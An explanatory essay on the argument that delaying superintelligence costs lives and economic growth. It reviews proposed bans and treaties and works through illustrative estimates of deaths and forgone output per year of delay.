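# The cost of delaying superintelligence as an objection to banning it

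## What does the objection say, and what kind of ban does it oppose?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No one has built it, but several AI companies intend to. A number of scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to prohibit it, mostly because they fear that people could not control such a system and that it might kill everyone. The cost of delay is an argument against such a ban. If superintelligence could cure diseases, slow ageing and speed up economic growth, then with each year of delay some people die or stay poor because the cures or the growth come too late for them. People who raise this objection say that supporters of a ban accept these losses in exchange for a smaller chance of catastrophe, and have to show that the exchange is worth making.

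Much depends on the catastrophe probability, often written P(doom), which is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone or nearly everyone. Estimates vary widely and don't always refer to the same event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances cause human extinction. It also cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and gives a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, a wider category than extinction. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants development halted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, hold that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly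 kill everyone.

Whose losses count also matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal view, which also counts the welfare of possible future people. On both views, extinction would deprive everyone now alive of the rest of their lives, but the impersonal view also counts the loss of every generation that would have followed. Someone who takes the person-affecting view will therefore give deaths from disease and ageing more weight, relative to extinction, than someone who takes the impersonal view.

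Bostrom's conclusions about delay have depended on that choice. In 2003 he raised the opportunity cost of delayed technology, but he reasoned impersonally, and on that view even a very long delay can be best if it lowers the risk of extinction. In 2026 he set future generations aside, asked what would be best for people now alive, and concluded that they can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. He left the impersonal analysis of timing for later work, so he did not retract his 2003 argument in the 2026 paper.

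### The proposals and their terms

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and put a model agreement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website. Countries that joined would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence by any means. They would also promise not to permit work that materially advances toward it, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The draft's working definition of superintelligence is an AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A new international agency would enforce the agreement by overseeing every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which is very small for a data centre.

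The treaty would have unlimited duration. Members would review it every three years, but one negative vote could block an amendment to the main text. A country could leave on 12 months' notice if it first gave up or disabled its large chip clusters. Other countries could still use force against it if it then set out to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that treaties often have no expiry date and do not necessarily last forever. They left out any plan for resuming AI development because they thought it would be harder to agree on than the halt.

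In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long wait.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is similar but has a stated end point. The halt would last until superintelligence can be developed safely, which they say could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would prohibit any new training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of how much computation went into a model). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took roughly four times that. The limit is therefore far below superintelligence, and the agreement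 would also stop most improvement in general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

A far larger group has signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, released in October 2025. By mid-2026 the institute had counted about 134,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Chase Hardin, 2026) gives the statement's full text, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.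 The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists broadly agree, or what would count as broad agreement.

By late 2026 the idea had reached two legislatures. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to the official summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

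The summary defines superintelligence as any system that can disempower humanity or can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. Because matching is enough, the definition includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Casar nevertheless told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). How many of those breakthroughs would remain possible under the ban depends on what systems that fall short of the definition can do.

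In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It sets no expiry date for the ban and no condition for lifting it. One clause bears directly on the cost of delay, because it would stop a developer on trial for deliberate work towards superintelligence from pleading that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind". The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment, and ministers would have a duty to seek a worldwide ban.

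Neither bill looked likely to pass. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from the legal news service Out-Law, noted in September that bills from individual British MPs very rarely become law, and that the American bill conflicted with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. Other American bills stop short of a ban. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models. The objection about delay hardly applies to such a rule, because it postpones very little until someone uses that ability.

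### Why the length of the ban matters

People use "ban" and "pause" loosely in this debate, which obscures a major difference between proposals: whether and when the restrictions would end. An indefinite ban has no end date and no condition that would end it. The draft treaty, the British bill and the permanent part of the American bill all propose this kind. A conditional ban ends when a stated condition is met, such as the Statement's scientific consensus or the opening of the new American agency. A fixed pause ends on a set date. The best-known call for something like one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

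How much people lose from a delay depends heavily on how long the ban lasts. A six-month pause would harm the people who die during those months and whom an earlier superintelligence would have saved. A fifty-year ban would outlast most adults now alive, so if superintelligence could have extended their lives, nearly all of them would lose that chance. A conditional ban could fall anywhere between these two, or never end if nobody can meet the condition.

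The length of the law is also only a rough guide to the length of the delay. What counts is the gap between the date when superintelligence arrives under the ban and the date when it would have arrived otherwise. If it was thirty years off anyway, a pause of two years now may cost much less than two years. And a ban in one country may delay the world only slightly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. (They meant this as an argument for a global agreement, but it also caps what a purely American ban could cost in delay, unless other countries followed.)

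### The objection in four premises

Set out as an argument, the objection runs like this.

1. Superintelligence would bring large benefits. For this to hold, it would have to be able to produce things like cures and faster growth, people would have to be able to direct it to those ends, and the results would have to reach patients and the poor.
2. A ban postpones those benefits. The ban would have to work, superintelligence would otherwise have to arrive sooner, and there must be no other route, such as ordinary medical research or AI built for a single domain, that delivers the same things about as fast.
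3. The postponement harms people. Some of those who die or stay poor during the delay would have to be people whom an earlier superintelligence would have reached in time, and missing out on a benefit that does not yet exist would have to count as a loss that policy should weigh.
4. The harm can exceed the risk that the ban avoids. There would have to be some way to put both on one scale, and on that scale the losses from waiting would have to outweigh the reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

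"The risk that the ban avoids" means the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, not the whole probability. Suppose a ten-year ban gives researchers time to lower that probability from 10% to 8%, and the world then builds superintelligence. The ban has avoided two percentage points of risk, which must be weighed against ten years of losses from the delay. Only a permanent ban avoids the full 10%, but it also gives up the benefits of superintelligence forever.

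The objection is only that the harm from delay *can* exceed the risk. If that is true, supporters of a ban cannot make their case just by pointing out that extinction would be terrible. But to show that a legislature should reject a particular bill, the objector has to argue, using numerical estimates, that the harm *does* exceed the risk for a ban of that length and breadth.

Critics of the American bill have mostly argued more loosely. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, said that a ban would sacrifice faster medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). He added that many of the most dire risks "remain speculative" and that China would continue regardless. These are three separate arguments, and they don't combine well. If China builds superintelligence at about the same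 time anyway, an American ban delays medical breakthroughs much less, and the main loss is national advantage. If the risks are mostly speculative, the comparison in the fourth premise is nearly settled from the start, but a supporter of the ban who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more has no reason to accept that they are.

Bostrom grants that launching superintelligence involves substantial danger, but says his objection holds even under very pessimistic assumptions. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may well kill the patient, but without it the disease will do so fairly soon, so a high risk can still be worth taking. About 170,000 people now die every day. In his simplest model, the only options are to launch now or never, and a success would extend remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching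 then raises the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the probability of catastrophe is below about 97%. In many of the cases he works through, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so he objects to long and indefinite bans rather than to every delay.

Yudkowsky and Soares also take the loss of life seriously. They grant that people would die because of a delay if superintelligence were safe, but reply that a rushed one "kills exactly the same people" it was supposed to save. If their near-certainty of doom means something like 99%, it exceeds even Bostrom's 97% threshold, and his simplest model implies that they should not launch. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or 50% cannot use that reply, and would need to argue that waiting makes the launch much safer, that future generations count, or that people could get much of the benefit some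 other way.

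## How many lives would a year of delay cost?

People usually quote a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which Bostrom uses for a world that forgoes superintelligence. That makes about 62 million a year, slightly below current United Nations (UN) figures. Statistics Times (2025), which republishes UN population data, gives 62.4 million deaths for 2024 and 63.1 million for 2025, or about 173,000 a day. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) also gives 63 million for 2025. *All countries*, a table from France's demographic institute, INED, implies nearly 64 million (7.7 deaths per 1,000 people in a population of 8.3 billion).

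All of these figures rest on the UN's 2024 revision. Its estimates stop at 2023 and the later figures are projections, which the UN should next update in July 2027, according to Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024). The World Health Organization (WHO) makes its own estimate for 2023, 61 million deaths, in *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). The Global Burden of Disease study, an academic project that estimates deaths for every country, puts that year's total at 60.0 million in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. A difference of a few million hardly matters here. The trend matters more, because the world's population is ageing and the UN expects deaths to keep rising, to about 123 million a year by 2100. A year of delay in the 2060s would therefore cover more deaths than a year of delay now.

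But an earlier superintelligence would save only some of the 63 million people who die. How many depends on what they die of, how quickly new treatments could appear, and who would get them.

### What people die of, and at what age

Chronic diseases cause about 74% of deaths, according to WHO's *Noncommunicable diseases*. WHO attributes the most deaths in 2023 to ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply (9.5 million), followed by stroke (6.8 million) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting form of lung damage (3.6 million). Dementia killed 2.1 million people, diabetes 2.0 million, and cancers of the lung and airways 1.8 million. The Global Burden of Disease study attributes 10.3 million deaths, or 17% of its total, to infections, childbirth, newborn conditions and malnutrition. Injuries cause most of the remaining deaths, which make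 up a little under a tenth of the total.

These shares are less certain than the total. WHO reports that only about a third of deaths in 2023 came with any information about their cause, so statisticians have to model the causes of the rest.

The mean age at death in 2023 was 63.4 years worldwide, but 80.9 for women in high-income countries and 35.6 for men in sub-Saharan Africa. About 4.7 million of the dead were children under five, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*, a companion paper. To account for age at death, the Global Burden of Disease study also counts years of life lost, the years each person could still have expected to live under a standard life table. Dividing these years by the number of deaths gives an average of about 54 years lost per death from infection, childbirth, newborn conditions or malnutrition,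 and about 25 per death from any other cause.

Medicine could plausibly prevent or treat most of these causes of death, but some people die for lack of care that already exists. Measles killed about 144,000 people in 2023, although a vaccine has existed since the 1960s. Tuberculosis, which antibiotics usually cure, killed about a million. Existing care also makes a large difference to chronic disease. Between 2000 and 2023, deaths from ischaemic heart disease fell by 18% and deaths from stroke by 26% in high-income countries, even though their populations grew older. In lower-middle-income countries, both roughly doubled.

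Discovery matters most for dementia, many cancers and ageing itself. Deaths from dementia nearly quadrupled in high-income countries over the same period, so wealth and good hospitals don't solve that problem. Discovery matters least for injuries. Better trauma care would save some people, but medicine can do little for someone who dies at the scene of a crash or in an air raid.

If doctors cure an 85-year-old's heart disease, she may die of cancer or a stroke two years later. Curing diseases one at a time would postpone many deaths by only a little, unless someone also learned to slow ageing, which raises the risk of nearly all these diseases. So two people who agree that superintelligence would cure heart disease can still disagree widely about how much life would be lost to a delay.

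### The case for very fast progress

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the most detailed optimistic account. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and can order materials and direct laboratory work. This AI is somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, and the American bill's definition appears to cover it. He predicts that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

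Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are tools that other scientists can use widely, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He argues that a shortage of talented, creative researchers is the main thing holding such discoveries back. A small number of people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come years sooner. For example, biologists knew in the 1980s that bacteria had CRISPR as part of their immune systems, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.

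Since many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, a large population of AI researchers could pursue them in parallel. Amodei concludes that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold, which would fit a century's progress into a decade. He is very sceptical that it could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

He lists what might follow from this: prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, reductions of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says that he had no rigorous method for making the list and that its details will almost certainly be wrong.

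CRISPR shows that a lack of insight sometimes holds up a discovery. It is weaker evidence about the typical case, because discoveries that someone could have made earlier are easy to spot in hindsight, while problems that clever people couldn't solve for lack of data get much less attention.

Some of the extrapolations are also a stretch. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, which is a lot but less than 95%. He calls a doubled lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but he acknowledges that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood. Reaching 150 would mean changing how adults age. As evidence that this is possible, he cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and turtles that live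 for 200 years.

### Where cures get held up

Amodei acknowledges the obstacles, and much of the case against him draws on his own essay. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. An animal experiment can take months and a human study years, or decades if it tracks long-term effects. Biologists also lack clean data that isolate one process from the thousands of others in a living body, and more intelligence can't always make up for that. He answers that AI would not only analyse existing data but also design experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent better ways to measure.

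Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mostly because the drugs being tested barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. A drug with a large effect needs fewer patients and is easier to approve. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took nine months, and Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved them in two. He allows about a year for a typical drug that works very well.

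The COVID-19 vaccines are a favourable example, though, because the virus was so widespread that enough unvaccinated volunteers fell ill within months to show that the vaccines worked. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia or slow ageing have to wait for people in the comparison group to decline, however good the drug is. Amodei recognises this problem and guesses that the most important thing missing is a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that would quickly show whether a treatment was working. His timetable for longer lives depends heavily on someone finding one.

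Rentosertib, an early AI-designed drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has taken longer to test than to design. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule, and took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for testing. Xu and colleagues published the results of a mid-stage trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, more than four years later. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by about 98 millilitres on average at the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres on placebo. These results are encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients and was mainly meant to check safety.

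Another company, Recursion, used machine learning to help pick out REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain. It dropped the drug in May 2025 because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit. Both drugs came from far weaker AI than Amodei has in mind, so they are weak evidence of how good a superintelligence's drugs would be. But they do suggest that designing drugs faster would not remove most of the waiting time.

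If AI makes generating hypotheses and candidate drugs much faster, the bottleneck is likely to move to later stages such as testing, and untested ideas may pile up. A superintelligence that ran whole laboratories might clear much of that backlog, but it would still need the laboratories and volunteers for the trials.

After approval, someone has to make the treatment and get it to patients. The first CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, won approval for sickle-cell disease in late 2023, about eleven years after researchers showed that CRISPR could be used to edit genes. Clinics have to collect each patient's stem cells and send them away for editing, and the American list price at launch was $2.2 million. Pills and vaccines are much easier to make in quantity, so how quickly the cures reach patients depends a great deal on what kind of treatment they are.

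Amodei says that medicine has an unusually strong record of deploying drugs once they exist. This is truer of rich countries than of poor ones. Effective combinations of HIV drugs date from the mid-1990s. HIV deaths in low-income countries fell by 62% between 2000 and 2023, which is a great achievement but took decades. Over the same years, lower respiratory infections such as pneumonia killed more than 350,000 people a year in those countries, and WHO found no notable downward trend.

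About 17 million people a year die of chronic disease before the age of 70, and 86% of these deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries. Many could be prevented without new treatments. In September 2025, RTTNews' *WHO Warns Slowing Progress On Noncommunicable Diseases* reported a WHO estimate that spending an extra $3 per person per year could prevent 12 million deaths by 2030. If governments and donors don't spend that much, it is hard to be confident that they would pay for gene therapy. Superintelligence might make treatments far cheaper or poor countries far richer, but that is a further assumption.

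### What a year of delay adds up to

A one-year ban would delay the cures that superintelligence makes possible by a year. The people who would die because of the ban are those whom a treatment would have saved had it come a year earlier. Mostly, these are not the people who die during the ban itself. Even if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, many patients who are now close to death would die before anyone had tested a new drug on them.

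Suppose new treatments would prevent 10 million deaths in their first year, 20 million in their second and 30 million in every year after that. If the same rollout starts a year later, the figures become zero, 10 million, 20 million and then 30 million a year. Because of the delay, 10 million more people die in each of the first three years, and no more after that. The total, 30 million, is the number of deaths the treatments prevent in a year of full use. With a slower rollout, the same 30 million deaths would be spread over more years.

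So a bottleneck that only slows the cures down does not, by itself, reduce the number of lives lost to a delay. It shifts the losses further into the future, when more of the victims would be people not yet born (whom a person-affecting view leaves out) and ordinary medicine may have found some of the cures anyway. A bottleneck that permanently keeps treatment from some patients does reduce the number, because those patients would have died with or without the ban.

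By this reasoning, a delay can't cause more deaths than occur while it lasts. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, has argued that setting back major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. But at the present rate, about 630 million people would die in ten years, or roughly 665 million if the yearly number keeps rising as it did from 2024 to 2025. Those totals include some children not yet born, whom Barnett's figure excludes, and some people whom no medicine would save. His figure conveys that the toll could be enormous, but it is too high as an estimate for ten years.

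A more careful estimate multiplies four numbers: the deaths in a year, the share that new medicine could prevent, the share of those patients the treatments would reach in time, and the chance that the launch goes well. The inputs below are illustrative.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 63 million | 63 million | 63 million |
| Share that new medicine could prevent | 25% | 50% | 90% |
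| Share of those patients reached in time | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that the launch goes well | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| **Lives lost per year of delay** | **2.4 million** | **15 million** | **46 million** |
| Lives lost per day of delay | 6,500 | 41,000 | 126,000 |

In the low case, medicine could prevent roughly 17 million deaths a year, the number of people who die of chronic disease before 70. In the middle case, it could prevent close to 47% of deaths, the share that WHO attributes to the eight chronic diseases among its ten leading causes of death. The high case requires a treatment for ageing. Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to about 0.07%, the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. With 8.2 billion people, that would leave fewer than 6 million deaths a year, a fall of about 90%.

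The share of people that treatments would reach is the least certain input. Treatments that arrived only in high-income countries would reach about 14% of the people who now die of chronic disease before 70, so even the low case assumes that they reach some people in other countries. The middle and high cases for the launch fall within the range implied by Amodei's own estimate of a 10–25% chance of disaster.

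The high result is about 19 times the low one, mostly because of the two medical inputs. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of doom might put the chance of a good launch at 1%, which gives only about half a million lives per year of delay even with the high medical assumptions.

Fifteen million people are about 0.2% of everyone alive. If every life counts equally regardless of age, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.2 percentage points in the middle case, or about 0.6 in the high case.

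## How much economic growth would a year of delay cost?

Growth compounds, so a delay can keep costing people money long after it ends. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% a year without superintelligence and would grow by 10% a year with it. The 3% is close to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast of 3.1% for 2026, reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If the faster growth starts today, output a year from now is 10% higher. If it starts a year late, output is only 3% higher. After that, output grows by 10% a year in both cases, so the delayed economy stays 6.4% smaller than it would have been (1.03 ÷ 1.10 = 0.936).

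World output in 2026 is about $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses IMF data. Seven percentage points of growth on that base come to $9 trillion in the first year, or about $1,100 per person. The 6.4% loss then applies to a larger economy each year, so it reaches $21 trillion by the tenth year. The table repeats the calculation for boosts of one point and 20 points.

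| | 1-point boost (4% growth) | 7-point boost (10%) | 20-point boost (23%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output below what it would have been | 1.0% | 6.4% | 16.3% |
| Loss in the first year | $1.3 trillion | $9 trillion | $26 trillion |
| Total loss over ten years | $15 trillion | $143 trillion | $771 trillion |
| How far behind the world ends up | 3 months | 8 months | 10 months |

The last row is less than a year in every case because the world economy keeps growing at 3% during the delay. The dollar totals count a dollar in ten years as equal to a dollar now, so discounting would shrink them. They also assume that the launch goes well. If Yudkowsky is right, a delay would not forgo any boost to growth, because he has said he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies (quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

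The table also assumes that the boost lasts forever. Suppose instead that superintelligence brings ten years of 10% growth, and growth then falls back to 3%. With a one-year delay, the ten fast years run from year 2 to year 11 instead of year 1 to year 10. By the end of year 11, both economies have had ten fast years and one slow one, so they are the same size. The delay still costs $143 trillion over the first ten years, but nothing after that.

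Earlier technologies mostly followed this pattern. Syverson (2026) points out in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995–2004. Computers made the country permanently richer but did not permanently raise its growth rate. Superintelligence might be different if it also took over the work of making discoveries, which is one of the main things growth forecasters disagree about.

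### Why the forecasts differ so much

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu, the best-known pessimist, now estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by about 0.55% over the whole decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Amodei projects growth of 10–20% a year, according to Markus’ Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026).

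Acemoglu gets his low figure by estimating which tasks AI can do profitably and how much of the economy they make up. He thinks AI learns "easy" tasks, where success is simple to check, much better than "hard" ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. According to AI Frontiers, he considers only about 5% of output exposed to AI. Other economists use a similar method and get higher figures. Anthropic's estimate, based on how people use its Claude models, is 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, according to the blogger adhikars11 (2026) in *AI Economics*.

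These are estimates for AI that already exists or is likely soon. They are a poor guide to a system that could also do the hard tasks, so we can't conclude from them that delaying superintelligence would cost little economic growth.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question more directly. It reports a survey of economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters about the American economy, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. In a scenario where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.5% when no scenario was specified. With that difference of one percentage point, a year's delay would cost the United States about 1% of its output.

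The economists were very uncertain about growth in that scenario, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Those who expected modest growth cited slow adoption, ageing populations, and the years it takes to build power plants and factories. Several also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none has. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

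The models that produce explosive growth start from the fact that people can't be manufactured. In ordinary growth models, each machine added to a fixed number of workers brings a smaller gain than the last. If machines can do all the work, that limit disappears. An economy can build more machines, which produce more output, which pays for still more machines. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that growth could then rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. They assume enough energy and other hardware to keep up.

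The research group Epoch AI simulates this feedback in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys more computing power and better software, these automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. When they add several kinds of friction, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of those tasks.

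But GATE's default settings also gave 23% growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They say they can't fully explain why real investment is so much lower. It is hard to put much weight on the dates or exact growth rates from the model, but the model shows that fairly ordinary economic assumptions can lead to very fast growth.

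Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, accept the feedback but argue that "weak links" slow it down. These are essential tasks that machines can't yet do, and other tasks are poor substitutes for them. In one simple version of their formula, total output *Y* depends on the output of each task like this:

1/*Y* = 1/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>2</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>3</sub> + …

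If machines made the output of every task but one infinite, the terms for those tasks would fall to zero and total output would equal the output of the remaining task. A factory with unlimited designs and parts but only one safety inspector can ship no more than the inspector approves.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If growth is now about 2%, delaying that whole path by a year would leave output in 2075 about 0.5% lower. If the entire economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that even this is too slow. It reads the fastest scenario as reaching 13% growth by 2040, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation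 to come sooner.

No one has seen an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, so past data can't settle this. Ten per cent is reasonable for someone who expects AI to automate most work and research within a few decades, but it is well above what most economists expect.

### How much of the growth needs superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence gives up only the growth that permitted AI could not have produced. Suppose the best permitted AI would raise growth from 3% to 5% and superintelligence would raise it to 10%. A year's delay then lowers later output by 4.5%, compared with 6.4% if growth stayed at 3% during that year.

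Businesses could get much more from the AI they already have. AI Frontiers cites American census data showing that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had adopted AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas saw signs of AI productivity gains in national statistics by March 2026, after finding none earlier. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates the gains from existing kinds of AI by assuming that they spread much as earlier technologies did. According to Karger and colleagues, it projects that these gains will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. A narrow ban would preserve nearly all of them.

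The effect of a ban is harder to estimate if it allows AI that is much better than today's but not superintelligent, because the models differ on how much automation very fast growth requires. In GATE, such growth begins when AI can do less than half of all tasks, so a ban that allowed these systems might not reduce growth much for years. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only after machines take over the last weak links, so a ban that kept AI below that level would prevent the explosion but give up very little of the growth before it.

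The cost also depends on how much AI the ban covers. The American bill also covers AGI, so it would rule out most of the AI assumed in models of explosive growth. The low computing limit that Scher and colleagues propose could also reduce ordinary growth.

### What a small gain in progress is worth

Even small losses of growth add up to a lot of money. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, an April 2026 essay on the Abundance and Growth blog, the economist Matt Clancy imagines that American income per person grows by 2.1% in a single year instead of 2%, then returns to 2%. The extra 0.1% is worth $90 a year to the average American. Across 340 million people over 25 years of work, that comes to $765 billion.

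Clancy then assumes that medicine speeds up by the same proportion as growth. One year of faster progress adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to life expectancy. At $282,000 per year of life, the low end of an American government range, that gain is worth $479 billion. Together, the gains come to about $1.2 trillion. He gets about the same total from a fuller model that includes discounting and future generations.

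Opponents of a pause in AI could easily use Clancy's argument, though he doesn't discuss a pause. By his method, one year of the tiny boost Acemoglu estimates would be worth about $420 billion in income to Americans. This is a good argument against a ban so broad that it slows ordinary technical progress, but it has some gaps when applied to a ban on superintelligence alone.

In Clancy's example, the economy never makes up the missing year of faster growth. If the boost were temporary, a delay would push the fast years back and the economy would eventually catch up. He also values progress in general rather than a technology that might kill everyone. At the same $282,000 per year of life, a roughly 0.03% chance that all Americans die would cancel the whole $1.2 trillion. Adding his health figure to an estimate of lives lost to a delay would count the benefits of better medicine twice.

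Clancy does say that he means "broadly shared" progress, and his $90 is an average. For AI, the sharing is very much in doubt.

### Who would bear the loss

About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as less than $3 a day. If their incomes rose in line with world output, someone living on $2 a day would cross the $3 line after about four years and three months of 10% growth. With growth at 3% during a delay, a one-year delay would postpone that by about eight months, and under a permanent ban it would take nearly 14 years.

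In dollars, the poorest would bear very little of the loss. Seven per cent of $3 a day is about $77 a year, so all 800 million would lose at most about $60 billion in the first year, less than 1% of the world's total loss. But an extra $77 does far more for someone living on $3 a day than for someone with a comfortable salary. Because of this diminishing marginal utility, the dollar totals understate how much of the harm would fall on the poor.

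Poor people's incomes probably would not keep pace, though. Karger and colleagues cite work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that AI concentrates profits in the richest economies and undermines the strategies that helped poor countries grow quickly in the twentieth century. So far, demand for AI has mainly benefited countries in the technology supply chain, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026).

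Faster growth would make it easier for rich countries to afford to share the gains with the world's poorest people, but it wouldn't make their governments any more willing to pay. Giving every person in extreme poverty another $3 a day would cost less than $900 billion a year, about a tenth of the extra output in the first year of 10% growth. The same sum is less than 1% of what the world produces now, and rich countries don't pay it.

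Output is also an imperfect measure of what people gain. In GATE's default run, AI investment alone takes up 24% of world output at the start, and people don't directly consume what it buys, such as data centres. But output leaves out much of the value of better health, and of anything that superintelligence made free.

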